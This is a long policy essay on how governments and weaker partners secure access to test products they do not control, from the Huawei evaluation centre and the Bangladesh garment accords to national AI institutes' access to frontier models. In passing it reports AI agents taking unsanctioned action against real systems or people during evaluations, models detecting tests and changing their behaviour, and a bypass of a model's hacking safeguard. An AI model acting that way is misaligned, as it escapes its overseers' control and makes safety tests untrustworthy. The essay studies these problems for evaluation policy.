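The earlier bargaining example helps show when a second body is worth its cost. The stronger partner had an alternative worth 40 and the weaker had none, so they split a gain of 100 into 70 for the stronger and 30 for the weaker. Suppose the weaker partner now has its own laboratory, which is worth 20 to it even if cooperation stops. Running two laboratories means paying for some staff and equipment twice, which reduces the gain the partners can share.

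| Arrangement | Cost of duplication | Stronger partner gets | Weaker partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint body | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Two bodies | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Two bodies | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Two bodies | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Two bodies | 30 | 45 | 25 |

The weaker partner gains from having its own laboratory if the laboratory is worth more to it during a breakdown in cooperation than the duplication costs. The stronger partner does worse in every version with two bodies, so it has a reason to argue that a single body would be more efficient, which may be true.

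Much of the balance of power between sister organisations depends on what the weaker one can do alone. A ministry's laboratory is of very little use if the company stops cooperating and leaves it with no scanners to test. The British AI institute has expert staff, but it needs access to American models. China has advanced models of its own, and some of CnAISDA's members can test them without American help. The American and Chinese bodies are therefore less unequal in this respect than the British and American ones, though they trust each other far less.

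A joint body protects the weaker partner better than parallel organisations do when it controls something that the partner could not get alone. A poor country gains more from a vote on how Gavi spends its money than from an empty vaccine fund of its own. A joint body is also harder to abandon quietly. The American academy had to give IIASA's council formal notice before leaving, whereas the US government could change CAISI's job without asking Britain.

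The ministry could combine the two by joining a shared scanner centre and keeping a small laboratory at home. The laboratory would need only its own copies of the test results, a few scanners already in the ministry's hospitals, and enough engineers to repeat a test when the ministry doubted the result.

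## Bodies that join a company and a foreign government

A government that wants to examine a foreign company's product usually has to bargain for access, and the main thing it can offer is entry to its market. The balance of power may shift once the product is in use.

Suppose the health ministry has not yet bought any scanners. The company's machines are slightly better than a rival's, so choosing the rival would cost the ministry 2. If the company refuses to allow testing, the ministry expects hidden faults to cost it 12. The ministry would then do better to buy from the rival, and the company knows this. Five years later, the company's scanners are in every hospital, and replacing them would add 15 to the cost of switching, for a total of 17. That is more than the 12 expected from hidden faults, so the ministry would put up with untested machines. But it can still refuse to buy the next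 model, which no hospital has installed yet.

The economist Raymond Vernon described the opposite pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A foreign company that has built a mine cannot take it away, so the host government gains bargaining power after the investment. The patterns probably differ because a mine keeps its value if the company leaves, while a scanner or a telephone network still needs its maker's spare parts and software updates.

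### How Huawei came to pay for its own examiners

In 2003 BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, told government officials that the Chinese company Huawei wanted to supply equipment for a £10 billion upgrade of its network. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 and began installing the equipment in 2007. Officials did not raise the security question with ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by British parliamentarians. The officials knew that the government had legal powers to intervene, but they thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too serious, and the government would have had to compensate BT for its losses. The government's threat to refuse Huawei was therefore weak even before BT had installed anything.

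Other British operators bought from Huawei, and in 2010 the government persuaded the company to set up a laboratory to look for security flaws in its equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November. Huawei paid for it and employed the staff. The company had a commercial reason to agree, because American and Australian politicians distrusted it and a good record in Britain might reassure customers elsewhere. The Intelligence and Security Committee considered the government's use of this commercial motive a significant achievement.

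The centre started slowly. Huawei did not begin to release the software code that the testers needed until March 2012, seven years after the BT contract. Operators could choose whether to use the centre, and in 2013 only three of the five that bought Huawei equipment did.

The parliamentarians had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran the centre. When they learned that Huawei did, they objected that the company was policing itself and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. GCHQ disagreed, arguing that Huawei employees could see internal records that outsiders almost never saw, such as the company's database of known faults. It added that independent testers, such as a firm in Canada, had too little influence over the company.

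The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, supported GCHQ's position that the centre's staff should stay on Huawei's payroll. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone Huawei did not employ. But the review recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior managers and that a new board oversee the centre.

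### Who controlled the centre

The oversight board started work in 2014 and had eleven members by the time of its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Five came from government, including the chair, who ran the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ. Three came from Huawei, including the deputy chair. The centre's managing director also had a seat, and BT and Vodafone supplied one member each.

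The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the final decision, which is a stronger power than a casting vote. Huawei had some protection, because every member had to agree to any change in the board's terms of reference, and the chair and deputy chair had to agree on the auditor. The board also had no say over Huawei's business outside Britain.

The government had some control over the staff even though Huawei employed them. All staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the NCSC sponsored the checks. The checks typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), three recruits failed them and had to leave. The NCSC also approved the yearly list of products to test, after discussing priorities with the centre and the operators.

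### The yearly audit

The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work without undue influence from the rest of Huawei. The British government paid for the audit. The auditors examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, test planning and reporting, and whether Huawei supplied what the centre asked for. They did not assess the merits of the arrangement or the quality of the tests. The NCSC reviewed the centre's technical skill, although the NCSC's chief executive chaired the board and so had some stake in the result.

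Most of the auditors' complaints were minor. In the 2018 report, they found no record that the NCSC had approved the test plan, and noted that Huawei had delivered four pieces of hardware later than the agreed 12 weeks. Late deliveries continued, affecting six of nine hardware requests in 2020. The board accepted each time that the delays had not harmed the centre's work.

The centre's managing director controlled its money, staff and purchases under a letter of authority from Huawei. The letter expired in December 2020, and Huawei was late issuing the next one. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the company had since corrected this and that the centre's independence had not suffered. Even so, the managing director's independence from Huawei depended on Huawei renewing the letter.

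### What the centre found

The centre's most basic difficulty was confirming that the source code it examined matched the software in the network. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into the binary code that the equipment runs. If a tester converts the source code and gets a different binary from the one in the network, the tester may have inspected a different program. Huawei's process for building software was so disorderly that the centre often could not make this comparison. Until it could, the board offered the government only "limited assurance" about the equipment.

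The table sets out the board's main findings. Each report covers the previous calendar year.

| Report | Product tests completed | Main finding | Progress on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own software | One of four trial products fixed |
| 2019 | 39 | "Serious and systematic defects" in engineering and security | No credible plan |
| 2020 | 42 | The same defects, and many more vulnerabilities found | 17% of circuit boards with an outdated operating system updated or replaced |
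| 2021 | 24 | No overall improvement in quality | All reported vulnerabilities fixed, 25% of those boards still to do |

The 2019 report described problems in Huawei's products in unusual detail. In the software for a mobile base station, the centre found 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used security component. A later version of the software had only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The HCSEC Oversight Board also described Huawei's promise to spend $2 billion on better engineering as no more than a proposed budget for unspecified activities.

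These findings show that the centre could find faults, but not how many it missed. GCHQ had told the parliamentarians years earlier that nobody could search so much code and be sure of finding everything. Huawei also made the work harder by supplying different versions of the same product, and a company can overload its examiners this way without refusing them anything. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators.

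### Whether Huawei fixed the faults

Huawei usually repaired individual faults eventually. In 2016 the centre described many of the problems in how Huawei managed its code, but the company rejected the findings. Later work by the centre and the NCSC showed that the problems were real and existed across Huawei's product lines. After the NCSC found that many products relied on an operating system about to lose normal support, repairs in the network took 18 months to begin.

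In 2019, the centre also found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major fault in doing so, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The NCSC then required the company to rewrite the code. By the end of 2020, Huawei had rewritten some of it and fixed all these vulnerabilities.

The centre had much less success in changing how Huawei developed software. The board still saw no overall improvement in 2020, even after allowing for the effects of the pandemic. Huawei was selling equipment in 140 countries by 2013, so complaints from one of them may have been enough to make it repair British equipment but not rebuild its whole engineering process.

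### Why the findings could be so frank

From 2012 the centre sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so Huawei's headquarters could not edit the results before others saw them. The centre could also withhold information from Huawei, even though people on Huawei's payroll worked there. In 2019 Huawei had to wait for the full details of a nationally significant flaw in its product while the British side worked out how to protect its networks.

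The testers depended on the company for their salaries and on the government for their clearances. They also had scarce skills, and the board worried every year about losing them to other employers. A tester who can easily find another job has less reason to please their current employer.

Publication gave Huawei's directors an awkward choice, but the board's members unanimously agreed the 2018, 2020 and 2021 reports, including their criticism of Huawei. The company probably could not have blocked the conclusions, because GCHQ had the final say, and a public dispute might have looked worse than the defects.

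Huawei also benefited from the criticism. Huawei (2019) claimed that the report that year confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden means of access, and that its front doors were always open. The NCSC had said only that it did not believe the defects it had identified resulted from interference by the Chinese state. Poor workmanship was embarrassing for Huawei, but a finding of espionage could have ended its business in Britain. The centre never reported espionage, so its record does not show whether the arrangement would have survived such a finding.

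### What became of the centre after 2020

The United States had no seat on the board, but it did more to change the centre's work than any member. In May 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named organisations, and it later added Huawei's UK company, which owned the centre. The centre had trouble getting some of its testing tools. Huawei also began replacing American parts in its products, so the centre would have to put more effort into examining hardware.

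Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, on 1 November 2020. The new company was not on the list, but Huawei still owned it indirectly.

After the United States tightened its rules in May 2020, the NCSC doubted that it could still vouch for some new products. In July the British government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. Ministers expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. They had no plans to remove Huawei's equipment from older mobile networks or broadband. The ministry in the scanner example could likewise refuse the next model much more cheaply than it could replace the machines it already had.

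The oversight board had no part in the decision. Its 2021 report was the last to appear for some time. In it, the board complained for the first time that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed, amid uncertainty about forthcoming telecoms legislation. It insisted that nothing should limit this freedom and reported that Huawei understood the board's position.

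The British government then stopped publishing the reports. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a newspaper report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, made the decision. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, the centre's work continued in Banbury, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* describes how the government has also replaced the oversight board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". Officials may still receive the centre's findings, but the public no longer does, because the government, the partner that had pressed for openness, chose to stop publishing them.

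### Garment factories in Bangladesh

Unions in Bangladesh's garment industry gained a way to take a stronger partner to binding arbitration, which neither side had at the Huawei centre. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which contained several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands, most of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair.

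Local factory owners controlled the buildings that needed inspecting but depended on the brands' orders. The brands promised to stop buying from any supplier that refused inspections or repairs. They also funded the programme, each paying up to $500,000 a year, roughly in proportion to its purchases. The chief inspector could not work for a brand, a union or a factory.

Under the Accord, a union that thought a brand had broken its promises could go to the steering committee and then to arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision. The two federations brought two cases in 2016, accusing brands of failing to get their suppliers to make repairs on time. Both cases settled, one for $2.3 million, so the arbitrators never ruled on whether the brands had broken the agreement.

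Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies formed a rival body, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in July 2013. The Alliance also inspected factories and cut off those that failed to make repairs. But unions were not parties to its founding agreement, so they could not bring a claim against a brand that failed to meet its commitments. Arbitration under the Accord gave unions a remedy against the companies that paid for the inspections, although it did not help inspectors find more building defects.

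The Bangladeshi government signed neither the Accord nor the Alliance agreement. It had its own safety plan with local employers and unions, and its inspectors were responsible for the factories that the two foreign-backed programmes left out. It had no vote on how either programme judged factories in Bangladesh, but both had to follow Bangladeshi law. In 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office. The Accord got more time, and in 2019 it agreed with the factory owners' association to hand its work to a local body.

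That body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over in June 2020. Brands, factory owners and unions have equal numbers of seats on its board. The owners had no seats on the Accord's steering committee, but they now have a third of the votes in the body that inspects their buildings. In 2021, brands and unions signed a new International Accord, which kept binding arbitration between them and left inspections to the Council. Unions can still take a brand to arbitration, but they may have to rely on evidence from a Council that the owners help govern.

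### Microsoft, G42 and two governments

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so the company was closely tied to the government. American officials had worried about G42's links with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. They had leverage over G42 largely through export controls, because it needed the US government's permission to import the advanced American chips it wanted.

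Microsoft and G42 announced that the investment was backed by a binding agreement that gave both governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. In May 2024 Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would avoid the Emirati courts.

The companies did not publish the agreement when they announced the deal, so outsiders could not see exactly what G42 had promised, who would check that it kept its promises, or what either government had the right to inspect. The governments may know much more. As publicly described, though, the deal would have Microsoft enforce rules against a company in which it had just invested $1.5 billion, and Microsoft might lose money if it enforced them strictly.

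### Which features matter most

The table ranks the features that help a partner that doesn't have the product reach its own judgement. In Bangladesh, the "product" is the factory building, and the unions are the partner that doesn't have it.

| Rank | Feature | Huawei centre | Bangladesh Accord | Microsoft–G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to the real product | Source code from 2012, but often no proof that it matched the equipment | Inspections inside factories | Not public |
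| 2 | Control of what to test and what to conclude | British government | Independent chief inspector | Not public |
| 3 | Testers the company cannot choose alone | Government clearance and a lead role in senior appointments | Inspector independent of brands and factories | Not public |
| 4 | Results that bypass the company | Sent to government and operators at the same time | Published inspection reports | No published results when announced |
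| 5 | A penalty the company cannot veto | Limits on future sales | Arbitration and lost orders | Financial penalties, according to Microsoft |
| 6 | Money from outside the company | Only for the audit | No, brands paid | Not public |

Access is the most important feature because the others are of little use without it. The centre had cleared staff and a government-approved director before March 2012, but it could not fully assess Huawei's products until the company released the code. Control of the test list is second, since a company that chooses which products to submit can withhold its worst one from testing.

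The low rank of money may be surprising, given how much control funders can get from earmarking. Huawei paid for nearly everything at the centre and still received findings that its engineering was seriously defective. But the British government could draw on GCHQ's expertise and refuse future sales. A company that paid for a laboratory in a country without that expertise or the ability to refuse sales might get more favourable findings.

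Penalties rank below access and staff because a government can form a judgement without being able to punish anyone, but this ranking is also debatable. Huawei might never have opened its code to the centre if it had not wanted to keep selling in Britain and reassure customers elsewhere. A government that has yet to buy the product should therefore secure access in the first contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

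## Who controls access to the AI models being tested

A national AI institute often has less bargaining power with an AI developer than Britain had with Huawei. The most advanced models usually run on the developer's own computers, and testers reach them over the internet, so the developer can end a test by closing the testers' account. The developer's government may also forbid it to give them an account.

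### From request to result

Most institutes want access to models before their public release, which normally requires an agreement with the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). CAISI, the American institute, also works by agreement. The memoranda it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 gave it access before and after release but were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

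On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

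Which version of a model testers receive matters as much as when they receive it. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. A public version may refuse to help with hacking even though the underlying model could do it well, so a tester with only that version would learn more about its refusals than about the model's hacking ability.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from across the American government can take part, and they give feedback through a national security task force that CAISI convenes. Foreign institutes have no role in this process.

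NIST did not announce how long CAISI has access to each model, who may read a draft report, or whether a developer can ask for changes to it. Under the announced terms, nobody outside the US government and the developer has a right to see the findings, unlike at the Huawei centre.

If a test goes badly, the developer decides what to do. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements". Anthropic itself chose to hold back its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Security experts widely cited the findings. Publishing findings puts some pressure on a developer, but only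 if the institute has had access to the model and is free to publish.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Private evaluators have described more of their working conditions than the national institutes have. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit that time, then got only four days. A voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

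Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the company can still release the model. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

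Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power from them, and it acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms. It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and people with the right skills have often worked with the developers.

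The consulting firm Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This may let them see far more, but Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so it has a reason not to upset Anthropic.

A publicly funded national institute avoids some of these pressures because no developer pays its salaries. But it still needs access to each developer's next model, so an institute that published a harsh report might worry that the developer would be less helpful next time, even if the developer had made no threat.

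NPR found no common standards for what an evaluation report must include or leave out. Developers often publish results in a "system card", a document released with a new model, but give little detail about how evaluators reached them. If the results show no problems, readers may be unable to tell whether the model did well or the test was rushed.

### When the home state also has to agree

AISI needs foreign developers to consent and their home state not to object. The home state can stop a test without passing a law, because a company that wants to protect its relations with the government may comply with an informal request.

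Suppose a British test is worth 5 to an American developer because it provides free expert help in finding faults. If the White House asks the company not to share the model, and the company would lose 20 through lost contracts or new restrictions by defying the request, it will withhold the model. Britain could change that by offering something worth more than 15, or by imposing a penalty of more than 15 for refusing. If the US government made sharing illegal, with a penalty worth 100, Britain's penalty would have to exceed 95.

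If Washington dropped its objection, the original 5 would be enough again. Britain would regain access without gaining any power over the company. This makes lobbying Washington attractive, but Washington could change its mind later.

The home state can block others' access to models, but its own access is less secure. The American institute has relied on voluntary agreements to get models, while the Commerce Department has threatened criminal penalties to stop a company from giving them to foreigners. Punchbowl News' *AI Next Steps Letter* (May 2026) asked the US administration what policies would be needed if a company decided not to share a model or national security information with the government.

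### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to the Mythos or Fable models, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes.

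The order was aimed at foreign access, but Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. It therefore switched off both models for everyone that day, including American users.

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had acted because they knew of a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. The company said they had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. It added that, with the safeguard bypassed, the model had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

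Anthropic and the US government were already in dispute. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. It is unclear whether this affected the June order. But a foreign institute can lose access because of a company's dispute with its own government, even when the institute has no part in it.

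The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Export-control specialists told Reuters that companies generally provide AI models through remote access, which the regulations do not control. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, calls the government's claim of authority novel. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same day. A company threatened with prompt criminal and civil penalties may not want to wait for a court to decide whether the government can impose them.

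Four days after the order, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order's wording still covered AISI's staff like any other foreigners.

Anthropic's technical staff met American officials almost every day to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restrictions, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that operated and defended critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the restrictions on both models, 18 days after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

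Chatham House criticised the administration's approach as volatile and argued that it undercut global safety. The order also unsettled other national institutes. The head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, that delegates at a meeting in Seoul had called for access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action. This was a modest request, since advance information would help them prepare for an order but would not let them stop it.

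### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

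Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

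A senior American official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier (most advanced) model because "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's early test of Astra is compatible with that policy if the Americans had tested the model first. But Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy.

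The request forced the companies to either withhold their models from a well-resourced tester or risk displeasing the White House. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico report, quotes Anthropic as saying it was working with the US government to give more partners at home and abroad access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not explained why it left out AISI, and it is unclear whether the White House made its request before Mythos 5.1 came out.

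Britain lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before launch, but ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 22 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. It is not publicly known whether AISI also missed early tests of these models. The developers may have lost out too, because Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

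Delayed access can defeat the purpose of a test. If American officials finish their review on the day of the launch, a British test that starts the next day can no longer influence the decision to release. The delay may also put British cyber defenders at a disadvantage. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Whoever has such a model first can start finding and repairing flaws before others do.

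The block lasted a few weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Trump's spokespeople did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

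Narayan had lobbied for the change. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping bring ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was confident the tests would go ahead, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes AISI's agreements with developers as voluntary, as they had been before the block.

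Washington could interrupt AISI's work even though the British institute had much more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Star reports that AISI had £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure may cover several years, but the gap is still very large.

Later in October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI. That could pay for more staff and better tests, which might make developers keener to work with it. The government also announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is largely computing and model credits, technical support and access to their models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. The credits are useful only while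 the lab can use the models.

### Access by law

The European Union can demand access to a model. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement through its AI Office. The Commission can ask for documents and, if they are not enough, for access to the model itself, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and can fine a developer that refuses.

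These powers would have helped AISI with a reluctant company, but not with restrictions imposed by the American government. If the US banned foreign access to a model and the EU demanded it, the developer would face penalties whichever it obeyed. It might leave the European market or withhold its newest model there. The Act applies to American companies because they want to sell in Europe, so a developer that releases a model only to American organisations may face little risk of penalties under it.

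The enforcement powers also mainly concern models already on the market, and do not guarantee European officials a place among the first testers. In September, Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5 while American organisations had Mythos 5.1. This shows that a large market does not automatically get the newest version, but it is little evidence of how the Commission's powers work, because ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on these models.

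Few other places outside the United States and China have comparable powers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of nineteen countries and the EU in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They count none of the twenty as home to a developer of the most advanced models. Eleven of the twenty have a body that evaluates AI. The EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, but the others, including AISI, have no enforcement powers.

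Of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI found across sixteen jurisdictions, only six were in binding law. Just two of those six placed a duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Self-assessment was the most common arrangement, appearing in 90 provisions, while 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. The table shows the main ways governments get AI tested.

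| Route | Examples | What can make a company cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU | Fines and other enforcement powers |
| Agreement with a public tester | Britain, Canada | Goodwill and the benefits of outside expertise |
| Government purchasing | Japan | The wish to sell to the government |
| Published testing methods | Singapore, India | Mostly the company's own choice |
| Powers borrowed from another field | Australia, United Arab Emirates | A public buyer's conditions or a financial regulator's supervision |

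A government can have more influence over companies than its legal powers suggest. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even when it creates no legal duty. However, Japan's purchasing rules bind only those who sell to the government.

A government may also have legal powers that it cannot enforce in practice. Anton Leicht, an analyst whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that enforcing the AI Act against the leading developers is politically fragile and that countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. The June order gives his argument some support, because the US government was willing to intervene forcefully over models it considered vital to national security. But a legal power can give a company a reason to cooperate before a government uses it.

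The study is a working paper based on the rules as of 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. It therefore cannot show how willing the Commission is to use those powers against an American company, and the Commission has had little time since then to build a record of using them.

### Why companies and Washington want control

Security is a good reason to limit access. A model without safeguards could help a hacker or a hostile government, and every additional tester increases the risk of a leak. If a new model can find flaws in software that the US government uses, it is also understandable that Washington wants to protect its own systems first.

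Testing can be dangerous too. According to Schwab and colleagues, AISI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people in nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar accounts of their own tests that month, so the problem is not limited to foreign evaluators. The danger justifies strict rules on how anyone tests a powerful model.

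These arguments support background checks, secure rooms and some delay. They do less to justify keeping the access rules secret. The Trump administration declined to publish its AI security framework, and organisations on the left and right asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A foreign institute that does not know the criteria cannot easily show that it meets them.

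Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A tester who sees how a developer trained its model could reveal methods that cost a great deal to develop, perhaps by taking a job with a competitor. But secrecy can prevent a proper check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify the program's proprietary method, so it allowed judges to use the program only with restrictions and written warnings.

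COMPAS is simple enough that a statistician could assess it if the company disclosed the method. Rost argues that advanced AI is harder to assess because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that even full access to a model and its training records does not solve this problem. Greater access may still help evaluators look for signs that a model is behaving differently during a test.

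In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements that give four outside evaluators much more than a few days with a finished model. Depending on the evaluation, they can see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements partly to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord signed in September. A foreign national institute that wanted the same access would be asking for the material that developers and their home governments have most reason to guard.

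## Joint testing by national AI institutes

A national institute that cannot get the newest models can still test downloadable ones together with other institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has mostly worked this way. Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it was renamed in late 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China is not a member.

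Shortly before its first meeting in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right. The paper proposed full voting rights for countries with established institutes, and a small secretariat in which Britain and the United States would probably hold the permanent seats. That plan would have written the inequality between members into public rules.

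The network has no binding rules and can only recommend methods, so members may ignore its guidance, such as the British institute's 2026 publication *International Consensus and Open Questions in AI Evaluations*. In the joint tests, control depends more on who does which job than on votes.

### How a joint test runs

By October 2026 the network had published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a single model in a pilot in November 2024. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or web search to carry out tasks.

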